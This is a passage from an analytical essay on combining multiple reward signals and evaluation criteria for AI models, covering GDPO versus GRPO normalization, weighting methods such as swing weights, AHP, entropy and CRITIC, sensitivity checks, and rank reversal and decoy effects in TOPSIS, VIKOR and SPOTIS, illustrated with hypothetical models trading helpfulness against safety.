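On mathematics problems, the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult competition, are below, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

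| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made answers much shorter and less accurate on this test, but GDPO lost less accuracy. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" fits the length results better than the accuracy results. AIME has 30 questions, so a three-point difference in accuracy is about one question.

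On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward also began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising. In a programming experiment that rewarded passing tests, brevity and running without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer errors and fewer overlong programs.

### Lower weights and conditional rewards

Models trained with both methods learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, while correctness declined at first. A developer who cared more about correctness would lower the weight on length. The researchers tried this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditional reward, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. The table gives GDPO's averages over the five benchmarks, again with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

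| Weight on length | Reward for any short answer | Reward only for short and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% (0.2%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
| 0.5 | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 69.3% (1.6%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight barely changed anything. The paper attributes this to brevity being so much easier to learn than correctness that the model maximises it anyway. Normalization may add to the effect under GDPO. When 15 of 16 answers are short, a weight of 0.5 reduces the gap from 4.13 to 2.07, still slightly more than the correctness gap when half the answers are correct. But normalization can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO's results barely changed either.

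The conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose with the conditional reward too, but its average accuracy over the five benchmarks didn't change.

The conditional reward prevents brevity from making up for an error. Under the ordinary reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each score 1. Under the conditional reward, the short wrong answer scores 0, the long correct one scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2. Brevity then matters only among correct answers, much as a lower-priority goal does in lexicographic goal programming. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward also had a more predictable effect, since the share of overlong answers rose with each reduction.

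*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, reaches a similar conclusion from failures. Four variants of GDPO did worse than a baseline in which the other rewards depended on correctness, and the book warns against normalizing every reward alongside correctness. The evidence is messy because one of the runs became unstable and another ran out of memory.

### Noise, ranks and vetoes

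Dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining variation is mostly noise, but GDPO still gives that reward an equal share of the total. In the paper's example, normalization turns differences of 0.05 on such a reward into 1.41, enough to reverse the order of two answers.

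In their own tests on a newer version of the tool-use benchmark, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on the smaller Qwen2.5 model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower on the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%). These gaps are small, but they weaken the case that separate normalization is generally better.

To remedy this, He and colleagues weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that hardly varies gets little weight. With these weights, GDPO scored 34.0% and 36.6%. However, the mean depends on where the scale starts, so the choice of zero matters again. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so they must shift it upwards before using the formula. They acknowledge that the size of the shift affects the weights.

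*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another approach, which ranks the answers in each group and discards the sizes of their rewards, on the grounds that reward models learn only from comparisons. This reasoning goes a little far, since the training formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. But the estimates may be poor enough that only the order is reliable.

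In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use ranks to train a model that talks to simulated dementia patients. They rescale each rank to run from −1 to 1 and give tied answers the average of the ranks they span. For a pass-fail reward among 16 answers, the gap between a pass and a fail is then 16/15, or about 1.07, however many answers pass. The exchange rate between two such rewards therefore depends only on their weights, not on how common failures are, unless all the answers tie on one of them.

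Ranks still let a good result on one reward offset a bad one on another, which Song and colleagues did not want for safety. Under GDPO, an unsafe answer can have a positive advantage if it does something else unusually well. In a group where 8 of 16 answers are safe, an unsafe answer that is the only helpful one gets 3.87 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, a total of 2.87. Song and colleagues instead leave safety out of the sum and give any conversation with a safety violation a fixed penalty, −λ, in place of its other advantages. They conclude that a violating conversation always ranks below a safe one, but with five rank-based rewards added together, a safe conversation could score as low as −5, so this is guaranteed only if λ is above 5.

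## Weights: what they mean and where they come from

Song and colleagues left safety out of the weighted sum. A company that includes it has to give it a weight, such as 55%. The company may intend that number to express how much it cares about safety in general, but in the formula the weight is only an exchange rate, which depends on the scale of the scores. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve mistakes people often make in setting such rates.

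With p = 1 and the scores left as percentages, a safety weight of w makes a point of safety worth w/(1 − w) points of helpfulness. The method selects Ash below a weight of 60%, Birch between 60% and 62.5%, and Cedar above 62.5%. A weight of 55% therefore makes a point of safety worth 1.22 points of helpfulness and selects Ash. If the analyst first applies range normalization, the same weight makes a point of safety worth 1.96 points of helpfulness and selects Cedar. A manager who chose 55% without thinking of either scale has not expressed a preference for either model.

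### Importance without a range

The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls it a common beginner's mistake to ask people for weights based only on the names of the criteria. Its example is safety, which may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Suppose the company compares a new list of models with safety scores from 79 to 80 and helpfulness scores from 80 to 96. If a manager gives safety a weight of 70% and the analyst uses range normalization, one point of safety offsets about 37 points of helpfulness.

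To keep the exchange rate constant, the weight has to shrink with the range. If the range of a criterion falls from R to r, the analyst should multiply its weight by r/R and then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. Experiments show that people adjust too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found this with both methods it tested. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights: rating importance directly, rating the improvement from worst to best on each criterion (swing weights), and saying how much of one criterion they would give up for another (trade-off weights).

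Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results on an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they fully adjust their weights to it. Fischer's direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's study was 0.34. Trade-off questions scored highest, but Fischer found that they gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

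Monat's example of a car buyer shows that even the better methods may not be good enough. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After range normalization to a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, scores 7.0 and the most expensive, an Accord, scores 3.0. Yet the Accord costs only $200 more and is better on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the weight on price drops to 0.179 and the Accord wins easily. But with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the level of Fischer's swing weights, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

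Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, suggest that people may not adjust their weights because they already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and a change in the list of options gives them no reason to revise it. Monat therefore recommends changing the scale instead of the weights. The buyer would decide which price deserves a 0 and which a 10, regardless of which cars are on the list, and could then use ordinary importance weights.

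A fixed scale stops a $200 difference from filling the whole scale, but the choice of endpoints still affects how much each dollar counts. Monat argues that using swing weights with such a scale would correct for the range twice. That seems mistaken, because the scale divides by the range but does not determine how much the whole range is worth, so someone still has to ask about that.

### Asking about the swing

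Swing weighting puts the range into the question. The Government Analysis Function's guide describes a version that works as follows:

1. Imagine an option with the worst score on every criterion, here a helpfulness of 80 and a safety of 70.
2. For each criterion, imagine raising that score alone to its best level.
3. Give the most valuable improvement 100 points and rate the others against it.
4. Divide each rating by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

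In the running example, raising helpfulness alone gives (96, 70), which is Ash, and raising safety alone gives (80, 80), which is Cedar. The company must therefore say which it prefers, and by how much. Suppose it prefers Cedar, and rates the improvement in safety at 100 and the improvement in helpfulness at 80. Ten points of safety are then worth 100 and sixteen points of helpfulness 80, so one point of safety is worth two of helpfulness. Birch scores 90, between Ash's 80 and Cedar's 100. It would overtake Cedar only if the company rated the improvement in helpfulness above 96.

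With only two criteria, the company mostly has to make the decision directly. The method is more useful on longer lists, where the company can use a few such judgements to rank dozens of options.

*Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) quotes a similar question from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book, about which criteria a person would rather move from worst to best. It also quotes Edwards and Barron, who wrote in 1994 that an earlier weighting method, SMART, was "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges. People have been slow to adopt swing weights in practice. Parnell and Trainor report that their engineering students say they understand swing weights but then go back to judging importance.

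Their remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. The group places each criterion in a cell. If one criterion is at least as important as another and varies at least as much, its weight must be at least as high. An important criterion with a small range can therefore get a lower weight than a less important one with a large range. The US Army used the grid to assess about 100 installations for its 2005 base closures. The grid also records the reasons for each weight, which a company might later need to explain to a regulator.

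### Comparing criteria in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, introduced a scale from 1 to 9 for rating how strongly one item outweighs another. The ratings fill a matrix, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers that the matrix multiplies by the same factor, λ. If the ratings for n criteria are perfectly consistent, λ equals n. Otherwise λ is larger, and (λ − n)/(n − 1) measures the inconsistency.

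Suppose a manager judges safety 3 times as important as helpfulness, helpfulness 3 times as important as speed, and safety 5 times as important as speed. To be fully consistent, the last answer would have to be 9 times. These answers give weights of 64% for safety, 26% for helpfulness and 10% for speed, with an inconsistency of only 0.02. This check can catch contradictions, but a manager who never thinks about ranges can still give perfectly consistent answers.

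Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren (2025), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, used a version of AHP that allows for hesitation. Seven experts compared fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety using phrases such as "at least very high importance". The method turns each phrase into a low and a high value on a scale from 0 to 6 and averages them across the experts. For fairness against robustness, the averages were 2.86 and 5.00. Fairness received the highest weight and explainability the lowest.

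The same experts then scored seven language models, all since superseded, from 1 to 10 on each criterion. GPT-4o had the highest weighted score, 6.77, followed by GPT-3.5 with 5.82. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 2 had the lowest, 4.99 and 4.94. The weights determine how many points on one criterion make up for a point lost on another, but the experts chose them by comparing the criteria's general importance, before scoring any model. The scores are also opinions rather than test results, so it is hard to say what a point of fairness represents.

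Aksoy and colleagues also tried eleven alternative sets of weights. Ten gave a single criterion 99% or 90% of the total, and the other weighted all five equally. GPT-4o ranked first every time, which they present as a sign of robustness. But a model can hardly rank first with 99% of the weight on each criterion in turn unless it has the best score, or ties for the best, on all five. GPT-4o therefore dominated the other models and would have ranked first with any positive weights, so the experts' priorities could affect only the order of the models below it.

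### Weights calculated from the scores

Some methods calculate the weights from the table of scores and ask nobody. The entropy method gives more weight to criteria on which the alternatives differ more. For m alternatives, it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each score by the total for its criterion, which gives shares sᵢ that add up to 1.
2. Calculate the entropy, e = −(s₁ ln s₁ + … + sₘ ln sₘ) / ln m, which is 1 when all the shares are equal.
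3. Take 1 − e for each criterion and divide by the sum of these values over all criteria.

The helpfulness shares of Ash, Birch and Cedar are 0.361, 0.338 and 0.301, and their safety shares are 0.313, 0.330 and 0.357. The values of 1 − e are 0.0025 for helpfulness and 0.0014 for safety, so helpfulness gets 65% of the weight. Safety gets less weight only because its three scores are closer together relative to their average. The calculation does not include the harm that an unsafe answer might do.

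That average depends on how the company records the scores. If it records the harmful requests each model fails to refuse, the safety figures become 30, 26 and 20. The gaps stay the same but are larger relative to the average.

| Safety recorded as | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Winner at p = 1, unrescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 35% | Ash |
| Harmful requests not refused | 17% | 83% | Cedar |

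*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) used entropy weights with TOPSIS to rank 14,904 custom GPTs by popularity. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that developers adapt and publish in OpenAI's store. The study then compared how easily popular and unpopular ones could be misused.

| Metric | Entropy weight |
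|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 0.3278 |
| Total stars | 0.2732 |
| Total reviews | 0.2724 |
| Average stars | 0.1266 |
| Creation time | 0.0000000375 |

Ogundoyin and colleagues wanted several metrics because developers can inflate conversation counts with automated tools. The entropy method nevertheless gave conversation counts the largest weight, presumably because a few GPTs have vastly more conversations than the rest. The other metrics still made some difference, as two GPTs that each had 25,000 conversations ranked above one that had 50,000.

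They conclude that creation time has an insignificant impact on popularity, but its tiny weight probably comes from the units. They converted each date to a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The timestamp for a GPT from late 2023 is about 1.7 billion, so a difference of a few months changes it by less than 1%. If they had counted days since the first custom GPT appeared, the values would have varied much more relative to their average, and creation time would have received far more weight.

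Total stars and total reviews probably measure much the same thing, yet together they get over half the weight. CRITIC, another data-driven method, tries to correct for such overlap. It gives criterion j a weight proportional to

σⱼ × Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ),

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of its range-normalized scores and rⱼₖ is its correlation with criterion k. A criterion loses weight if others already carry the same information. Suppose the company accidentally lists helpfulness twice. Entropy gives the two copies 39% each and leaves safety with 21%. CRITIC gives them 25% each and safety 50%, the same share as when helpfulness appears once.

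CRITIC therefore weights the two criteria almost equally, while entropy gives helpfulness nearly twice as much weight as safety. Both count as objective methods, but the analyst still has to choose between them.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CRITIC to weight three criteria for ranking 158 AI benchmarks: how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely they are reported for capable models. The weights were 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, all close to a third, but exactly equal weights would reverse the order of SimpleQA and BrowseComp, which ranked third and fourth. Zhu and colleagues describe their weighting as a way to eliminate subjective bias, but they set other parts of the formula by hand, including an 80–20 split between current difficulty and a projection of future scores.

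### The case for data-driven weights

Basilio, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Random Weight EC-TOPSIS Method for Ranking Companies on Social Media*, review the arguments for and against having experts set the weights instead of calculating them from data. Experts bring knowledge of the problem, but they may also bring private, corporate or political interests that favour a particular result. Wolny (2025) adds that weights from data are highly repeatable. Anyone with the same table and formula will get the same weights, which matters if a company ranks its own model against its competitors'.

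These are good reasons to distrust weights that an interested party chooses after seeing the scores, but a company could avoid that problem just as well by publishing its weights before running the tests. The formulas make more sense for a descriptive task, such as finding which benchmarks still distinguish between models, because the analyst wants to know how much the scores vary. They are unsuitable for a release decision. If every model became equally unsafe, for example, entropy weighting would give safety no weight. That would be harmless for ranking those models, but it wouldn't help the company decide how much helpfulness to give up to make them safer.

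### A weight is not a share of influence

A criterion with a weight of 50% can determine less than half the result, though readers often assume it determines half. With equal weights, p = 1 and no rescaling, the company's ranking is Ash, Birch, Cedar, the reverse of their order on safety. The company could truthfully say that safety makes up half the score, even though the least safe model comes first.

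Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?*, compared criteria's declared weights with their influence in several published indices, including two university league tables. They defined a criterion's influence as the share of the variation in the overall score that its own values can explain. This share was often very different from the declared weight, because some criteria vary more than others and many are correlated. Because of these correlations, there was often no set of non-negative weights that could produce the declared importance.

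This is a serious problem for publishers who present weights as shares of importance, but less so for a company that deliberately chose an exchange rate. If its candidate models are almost equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one it releases, however much each point of safety is worth. The company should publish the rate as well as the weight, so readers don't mistake one for the other.

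### What a year of life is worth in the Human Development Index

Readers can also work backwards from a published formula to its exchange rates. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income with equal weights. In 2010 it changed from an average of three rescaled scores to the cube root of their product. Martin Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much income the new formula treated as worth one more year of life expectancy. With income Y in dollars per person and life expectancy L, the rate is

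Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20),

where $163 and 20 years are the levels that score zero. For Zimbabwe, with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, this is about 50 cents a year. For Qatar, it is nearly $9,000. Under the old formula, the figure for Zimbabwe would have been about $18.

Zimbabwe's rate was so low because its income was just above the level that scores zero. When scores are multiplied, a small absolute gain on a score near zero is a large proportional gain, so a few extra dollars raised the index as much as several more years of life expectancy. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country could let life expectancy fall and still improve its index with slight economic growth.

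Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi defended the new index in 2011, arguing that it measures people's capabilities and that its rates should not be read as the value of a life. That is a fair point about the index's purpose, but governments watch the ranking, and the rates determine which improvements move a country up it.

### Testing how much the weights matter

Even carefully chosen weights are imprecise, so an analyst should check how far the weights can move before the winner changes. The range over which an option stays first is its weight stability interval. The safety weights that select each of the three models, with distances measured from (100, 100) and no rescaling, are as follows.

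| Distance formula | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Below 60% | 60% to 62.5% | Above 62.5% |
| p = 2 | Below 38% | 38% to 51% | Above 51% |
| p infinite | Below 25% | 25% to 43.5% | Above 43.5% |

A company that chose Birch with p = 1 and a safety weight of 61% would have little reason to be confident in that choice, since few people can state a weight to within two percentage points. The weight intervals also change with p. These checks work better for finished models than for training, where lowering a reward's weight may barely change behaviour.

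With many criteria, intervals calculated for one weight at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. The analyst can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each option ranks first. Basilio and colleagues' method, EC-TOPSIS, sets a range for each weight using entropy, CRITIC and, optionally, a third method. It draws random weights within these ranges, ranks the options each time, and gives each option its most frequent rank.

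The result can be no better than the ranges the weights are drawn from. For the three models, entropy and CRITIC give a safety weight between about 35% and 50%. With p = 1 and no rescaling, Ash would win every draw from that range. This would look robust, but a company that weights safety at 65% would choose Cedar.

Ranges based on what the company believes are more informative, but the results also depend on how the analyst draws values from them. Suppose the company is sure only that a point of safety is worth between one and three points of helpfulness, which corresponds to a safety weight between 50% and 75%. If the analyst draws the weight uniformly from that range, Ash wins 40% of the time, Birch 10% and Cedar 50%. If the analyst draws the exchange rate uniformly instead, Ash wins 25%, Birch 8% and Cedar 67%. The company's beliefs are the same in both cases, so it should not read these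 percentages as the probability that a model is the right choice.

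## How adding or removing an alternative changes the ranking

Adding a model that nobody would release can change which model ranks first, even when the weights stay fixed. Suppose a company adds a fourth model, Elm, which answers 94% of benign requests well but refuses only 40% of harmful ones. Ash dominates Elm, with scores of 96% and 70%. Several methods reorder Ash, Birch and Cedar once Elm is added, although the company has no obvious reason to rank them differently.

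Adding or removing an alternative can change the order of the others, which decision analysts call rank reversal. Belton and Gear reported it for AHP in 1983, and Triantaphyllou later reported it for TOPSIS. *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* illustrates why it seems irrational with an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose lemon tart over apple pie, then switched to apple pie when the waiter told him there was also ice cream. His switch violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not change the order of two others.

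### What a newcomer can move

If the analyst calculates the ideal, the anti-ideal or the scale from the listed alternatives, adding a new alternative can change any of them. Elm sets no new best score, so the ideal stays at (96, 80). But its low safety score moves the anti-ideal from (80, 70) to (80, 40) and widens the range of safety scores from 10 points to 40.

Under range normalization with equal weights, a point of safety was worth 16/10, or 1.6, points of helpfulness. Adding Elm to the list reduces this to 16/40, or 0.4. The new distances from the ideal are as follows.

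| Model | p = 1 | p = 2 | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| Birch | 0.525 | 0.404 | 0.375 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elm | 1.125 | 1.008 | 1 |

Adding Elm changes the winner from Birch to Ash at all three exponents. VIKOR uses the same normalization, so Ash also ranks first there for every value of v. At v = 0.5, its lead over Birch is 0.24, less than the 0.33 that VIKOR requires with four models, so VIKOR's compromise solution includes both. Without Elm, it included only Birch. Ceballos, Pelta and Lamata (2018), in *Rank Reversal and the VIKOR Method*, confirmed on randomly generated problems that VIKOR can reverse ranks, and found that this depended strongly on its parameter. They also found that a reversal may leave the top alternative in place, though here the top alternative changes.

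Under TOPSIS with its original normalization, Elm has the opposite effect.

| Model | Closeness without Elm | Closeness with Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | **0.574** | 0.764 |
| Birch | 0.543 | **0.823** |
| Cedar | 0.426 | 0.769 |
| Elm | – | 0.208 |

Adding Elm moves Ash from first to third and Birch into first. Vector normalization uses all the scores instead of just the extremes, so the ratio of the divisors changes only from 1.19 to 1.33. The change in the anti-ideal affects the ranking more. Ash used to rank first because its helpfulness put it far from the anti-ideal. Now that the anti-ideal has a safety score of 40, all three original models are far from it, so their ranking depends more on their distances from the ideal, and Birch is the closest. Moving only the anti-ideal would give the order Birch, Ash, Cedar. The small change in scale then puts Cedar just ahead of Ash.

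A new model can also change the order by moving the ideal, even without rescaling. Suppose a model with a helpfulness of 70 and a safety of 95 joins the original three instead of Elm. The ideal moves from (96, 80) to (96, 95). With unscaled percentages and infinite p, the largest shortfalls of Ash, Birch and Cedar change from 10, 6 and 16 to 25, 21 and 16, so Cedar replaces Birch as the winner. At p = 1 the order of the three could not have changed, because the ideal cancels out when their total shortfalls are compared.

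### Which combinations reverse

Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, tested three distance formulas on a textbook choice among four fighter aircraft, scored on speed, flying range and payload. They added a fifth aircraft, raised its flying range step by step, and tracked how two of the original four ranked against each other. With range normalization, they got these results.

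| Distance used in TOPSIS | Newcomer's flying range when the order reversed |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2.0 times the old best |
| p = 2 | 2.6 times the old best |
| p infinite | No reversal up to 3.0 times |

Chebyshev distance looks the safest only because it ignores most of the scores. The leading aircraft's closeness stayed at 0.5 throughout, tied with that of another aircraft that had the worst speed of the four. Shyur and Shih doubt that Chebyshev distance suits most decisions, and they identify conditions under which adding an alternative with the highest score on a criterion can still cause a rank reversal. Adding Elm causes one without setting a new best score. With range normalization and Chebyshev distance, TOPSIS ranks Birch first without Elm (0.51 against 0.50 for the other two) and Ash first with it (0.80 against 0.69 for Birch).

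Shyur and Shih also tried dividing each score by the best score on the list, with the anti-ideal fixed at zero. This combination is more stable, but it does not prevent reversal. They tracked only the same two aircraft and found no reversal between them, even when the added aircraft's range was ten times the previous best. But on their data, with straight-line distance, the other two swap places once the added aircraft's range reaches about seven times the previous best.

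In a later analysis, *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026) look for the conditions that allow a reversal. They again divide by the best score, and they add an alternative that sets a new best on one criterion. The higher maximum compresses the existing alternatives' normalized scores on that criterion, which hurts any alternative that owed its lead to that criterion. They conclude that two alternatives can swap places only if the higher-ranked one also has the higher score on that criterion, and that this is likely only if the two are nearly tied. In their example, two aircraft with closeness scores of 0.3800 and 0.3776 had swapped places by the time the added aircraft's flying range was a little over 1.2 times the old best. The analysis shows only when reversal is possible, although the abstract describes it as unavoidable under some conditions.

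Shih and colleagues also conclude that no reversal occurs if the added alternative leaves the best scores unchanged. Elm is a counterexample because it sets no new best score, but adding it under their normalization moves the anti-ideal and changes the TOPSIS order from Ash, Birch, Cedar to Birch, Ash, Cedar. In their later discussion, they account for this case by requiring both the ideal and the anti-ideal to stay fixed.

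They propose three remedies:

1. Identify the non-dominated alternatives, and re-examine the evaluation if one of them fails to rank first.
2. Check near ties, such as closeness scores less than 0.001 apart, for the conditions that allow a reversal.
3. Fix the ideal and the anti-ideal in advance.

Only the third recommendation addresses the cause. The first is odd because Ash, Birch and Cedar are all non-dominated and only one of them can win. The second would have missed Elm's effect because Ash led Birch by 0.031.

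### Fixing the reference points

Fixed reference points are sufficient to eliminate reversal in TOPSIS only if the scale is fixed too, although Shih and colleagues call them necessary and sufficient. In the test with range normalization, the normalized ideal and anti-ideal were always 1 and 0 on every criterion, but the order still reversed because the flying range that was normalized to 1 kept rising. The 2026 paper's practical version of the remedy adds a reference alternative with the maximum score on every criterion, which fixes the scale as long as no new alternative exceeds those scores.

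In *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, García-Cascales and Lamata (2012) had already proposed changing both parts, by replacing vector normalization and adding two fictitious alternatives, one with the best possible value on every criterion and one with the worst. Each real alternative's closeness depends only on its own scores and on constants, so adding or removing another real alternative cannot affect it. If the fictitious models score (100, 100) and (0, 0) and the company divides every score by 100, the closeness is 0.807 for Birch, 0.800 for Cedar and 0.797 for Ash, with or without Elm.

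A study of land for solar farms suggests what happens if an analyst makes only one of the two changes. In *El método TOPSIS relativo vs. absoluto*, Ceballos, Lamata and colleagues (2013) ranked 66,845 plots in the Spanish region of Murcia on ten criteria, with and without the fictitious alternatives. The two rankings matched on the full list because real plots already had the extreme values. They differed sharply for the eight largest plots, where the winner under ordinary TOPSIS came last once the fictitious alternatives were included.

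Ceballos and colleagues conclude that the version with fictitious alternatives is more stable, but their results include a reversal under that version. The plot that ranked first among all 66,845 ranked fifth among the eight, probably because they kept vector normalization, whose divisor still depends on which plots are listed.

SPOTIS, a method designed to be free of rank reversal, also uses a scale that doesn't depend on which alternatives are listed. In *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues ask the analyst to set a lower and an upper bound for each criterion. For each criterion, the method divides an alternative's shortfall from the ideal by the distance between the bounds, then adds the weighted results. When the ideal is at the best bounds, this is compromise programming with p = 1 and fixed endpoints, which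 amounts to a weighted sum.

Like any fixed endpoints, the bounds set the exchange rate between criteria and can decide the winner. Dezert and colleagues call it an open question whether any general principle could select the bounds. They suggest asking experts to choose them and then checking how sensitive the result is to that choice. In their example of four cars, they set price bounds of €14,000 and €16,000, and an Opel came last. Bounds of €10,000 and €20,000 would leave the winner unchanged but move the Opel to third.

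They think this freedom is not a very serious problem, because people usually know the physical limits of a criterion. Percentages have known limits, but a learned reward does not. Even with percentages, the full range from 0 to 100 may include levels that no serious candidate would reach, and if the bounds are narrower, the company has to decide what to do with a new alternative that falls outside them. Elm's safety score of 40, for example, would fall below a lower bound of 70. If the company keeps the bound, the order of the other three doesn't change, but if it lowers the bound to include Elm, the scale changes again, as it would under range normalization.

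### When the list should matter

Some researchers regard rank reversal as legitimate. Saaty and Vargas defended it for AHP in 1984. Milan Zeleny had already defended a similar effect for distances from an ideal in *A concept of compromise solutions and the method of the displaced ideal* (1974). He held that people judge options against the best that seems attainable, so a change in the ideal can rightly change their preferences. In the example, the newcomer shows that a safety score of 95 is possible. A company that had been content with 74 might reasonably become less satisfied with it and prefer Cedar to Birch.

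This argument applies to new alternatives that improve on the best scores. It does not justify the reversals that Elm causes, because Elm does not change the ideal. The argument is also weaker if the new alternative gets its high score on one value by scoring much lower on another. For example, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of benign ones is not evidence that a company can have both high safety and high helpfulness.

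The presence or absence of one option can also reveal something about the others. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* discusses research on animals whose choices seem to violate the independence principle, but who may be following a good strategy for this reason. If Elm and Ash came from the same training process, Elm's poor safety might make the company doubt Ash's score. The company should then revise its estimate of Ash's safety. Widening the range doesn't revise that estimate, and under range normalization it helps Ash.

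Hansson (1999), in *Preferences and Alternatives*, argues more generally that preferences are not precise enough until someone specifies the set of alternatives. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, note that many experiments have found that adding an option can change people's preferences among the existing ones. This may be a reason to use list-dependent formulas to predict people's choices, but it is a weaker reason to use them for advice, since people may turn to a formal method to avoid such effects.

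The defence is strongest when the ranking is a competition meant to show how each entrant compares with the others. A 10-point lead in safety is outstanding if every model scores between 70 and 80, but less remarkable if scores range from 40 to 80. A prize for relative achievement can take this into account. The same reasoning could apply to a leaderboard whose scores depend on the models entered, provided readers know what the scores mean.

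It does not fit a decision about which model to release. The harm from an unsafe answer and the harm from a needless refusal do not depend on whether Elm is on the list. If the company valued a point of safety at 1.6 points of helpfulness yesterday, adding or removing a bad model that it will never release is no reason to change that value to 0.4 today.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the list

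Someone who controls the list of alternatives can exploit rank reversal without changing a score or a weight. Marketers know a similar trick, the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more popular with buyers when it appears beside another that it dominates. Kościelniak and Tyszka (2019) review studies of this effect in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie*. Elm is such a decoy for Ash, because Ash dominates it but Birch and Cedar do not. The formula reproduces the effect under range normalization.

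Ash's developer could put Ash ahead of Birch by adding a decoy less bad than Elm. If the decoy's helpfulness stays at 94 and the weights are equal, how low its safety score must be for Ash to overtake Birch depends on p.

| Distance formula | Ash wins if the decoy's safety score is below |
|---|---|
| p = 1 | 69.3 |
| p = 2 | 58.7 |
| p infinite | 53.3 |

At p = 1, a decoy only one point less safe than Ash is enough. Cedar's developer could likewise add to the original three a model with a helpfulness of 60 and a safety of 78, which Cedar dominates. This would widen the helpfulness range from 16 points to 36, so a point of safety would be worth 3.6 points of helpfulness, and Cedar would win at all three exponents. Developers can easily make such models because lowering a model's performance is much easier than raising it.

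Removing dominated models before the calculation would exclude both decoys, but a developer could get around this rule by adding a model with a helpfulness of 97 and a safety of 40. This model is one point more helpful than Ash, so it is not dominated, and it would still make Ash the winner. If Elm were a genuine candidate already on the list, Birch's developer could also regain first place under range normalization by persuading the organiser to drop Elm.

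Fixed reference points prevent this kind of manipulation, but whoever chooses the bounds can still manipulate the ranking. A company or ranking organiser can limit this by publishing the bounds before it sees the scores and keeping them unchanged when new models are added.

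## Ranking AI models on several criteria

Some organisers of AI rankings fix their scales in advance, while others recalculate them for each list of models. A few explicitly use TOPSIS or VIKOR. Many more rescale, weight and add scores without mentioning these methods, but their choices also determine how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another.

### TOPSIS applied to six language models

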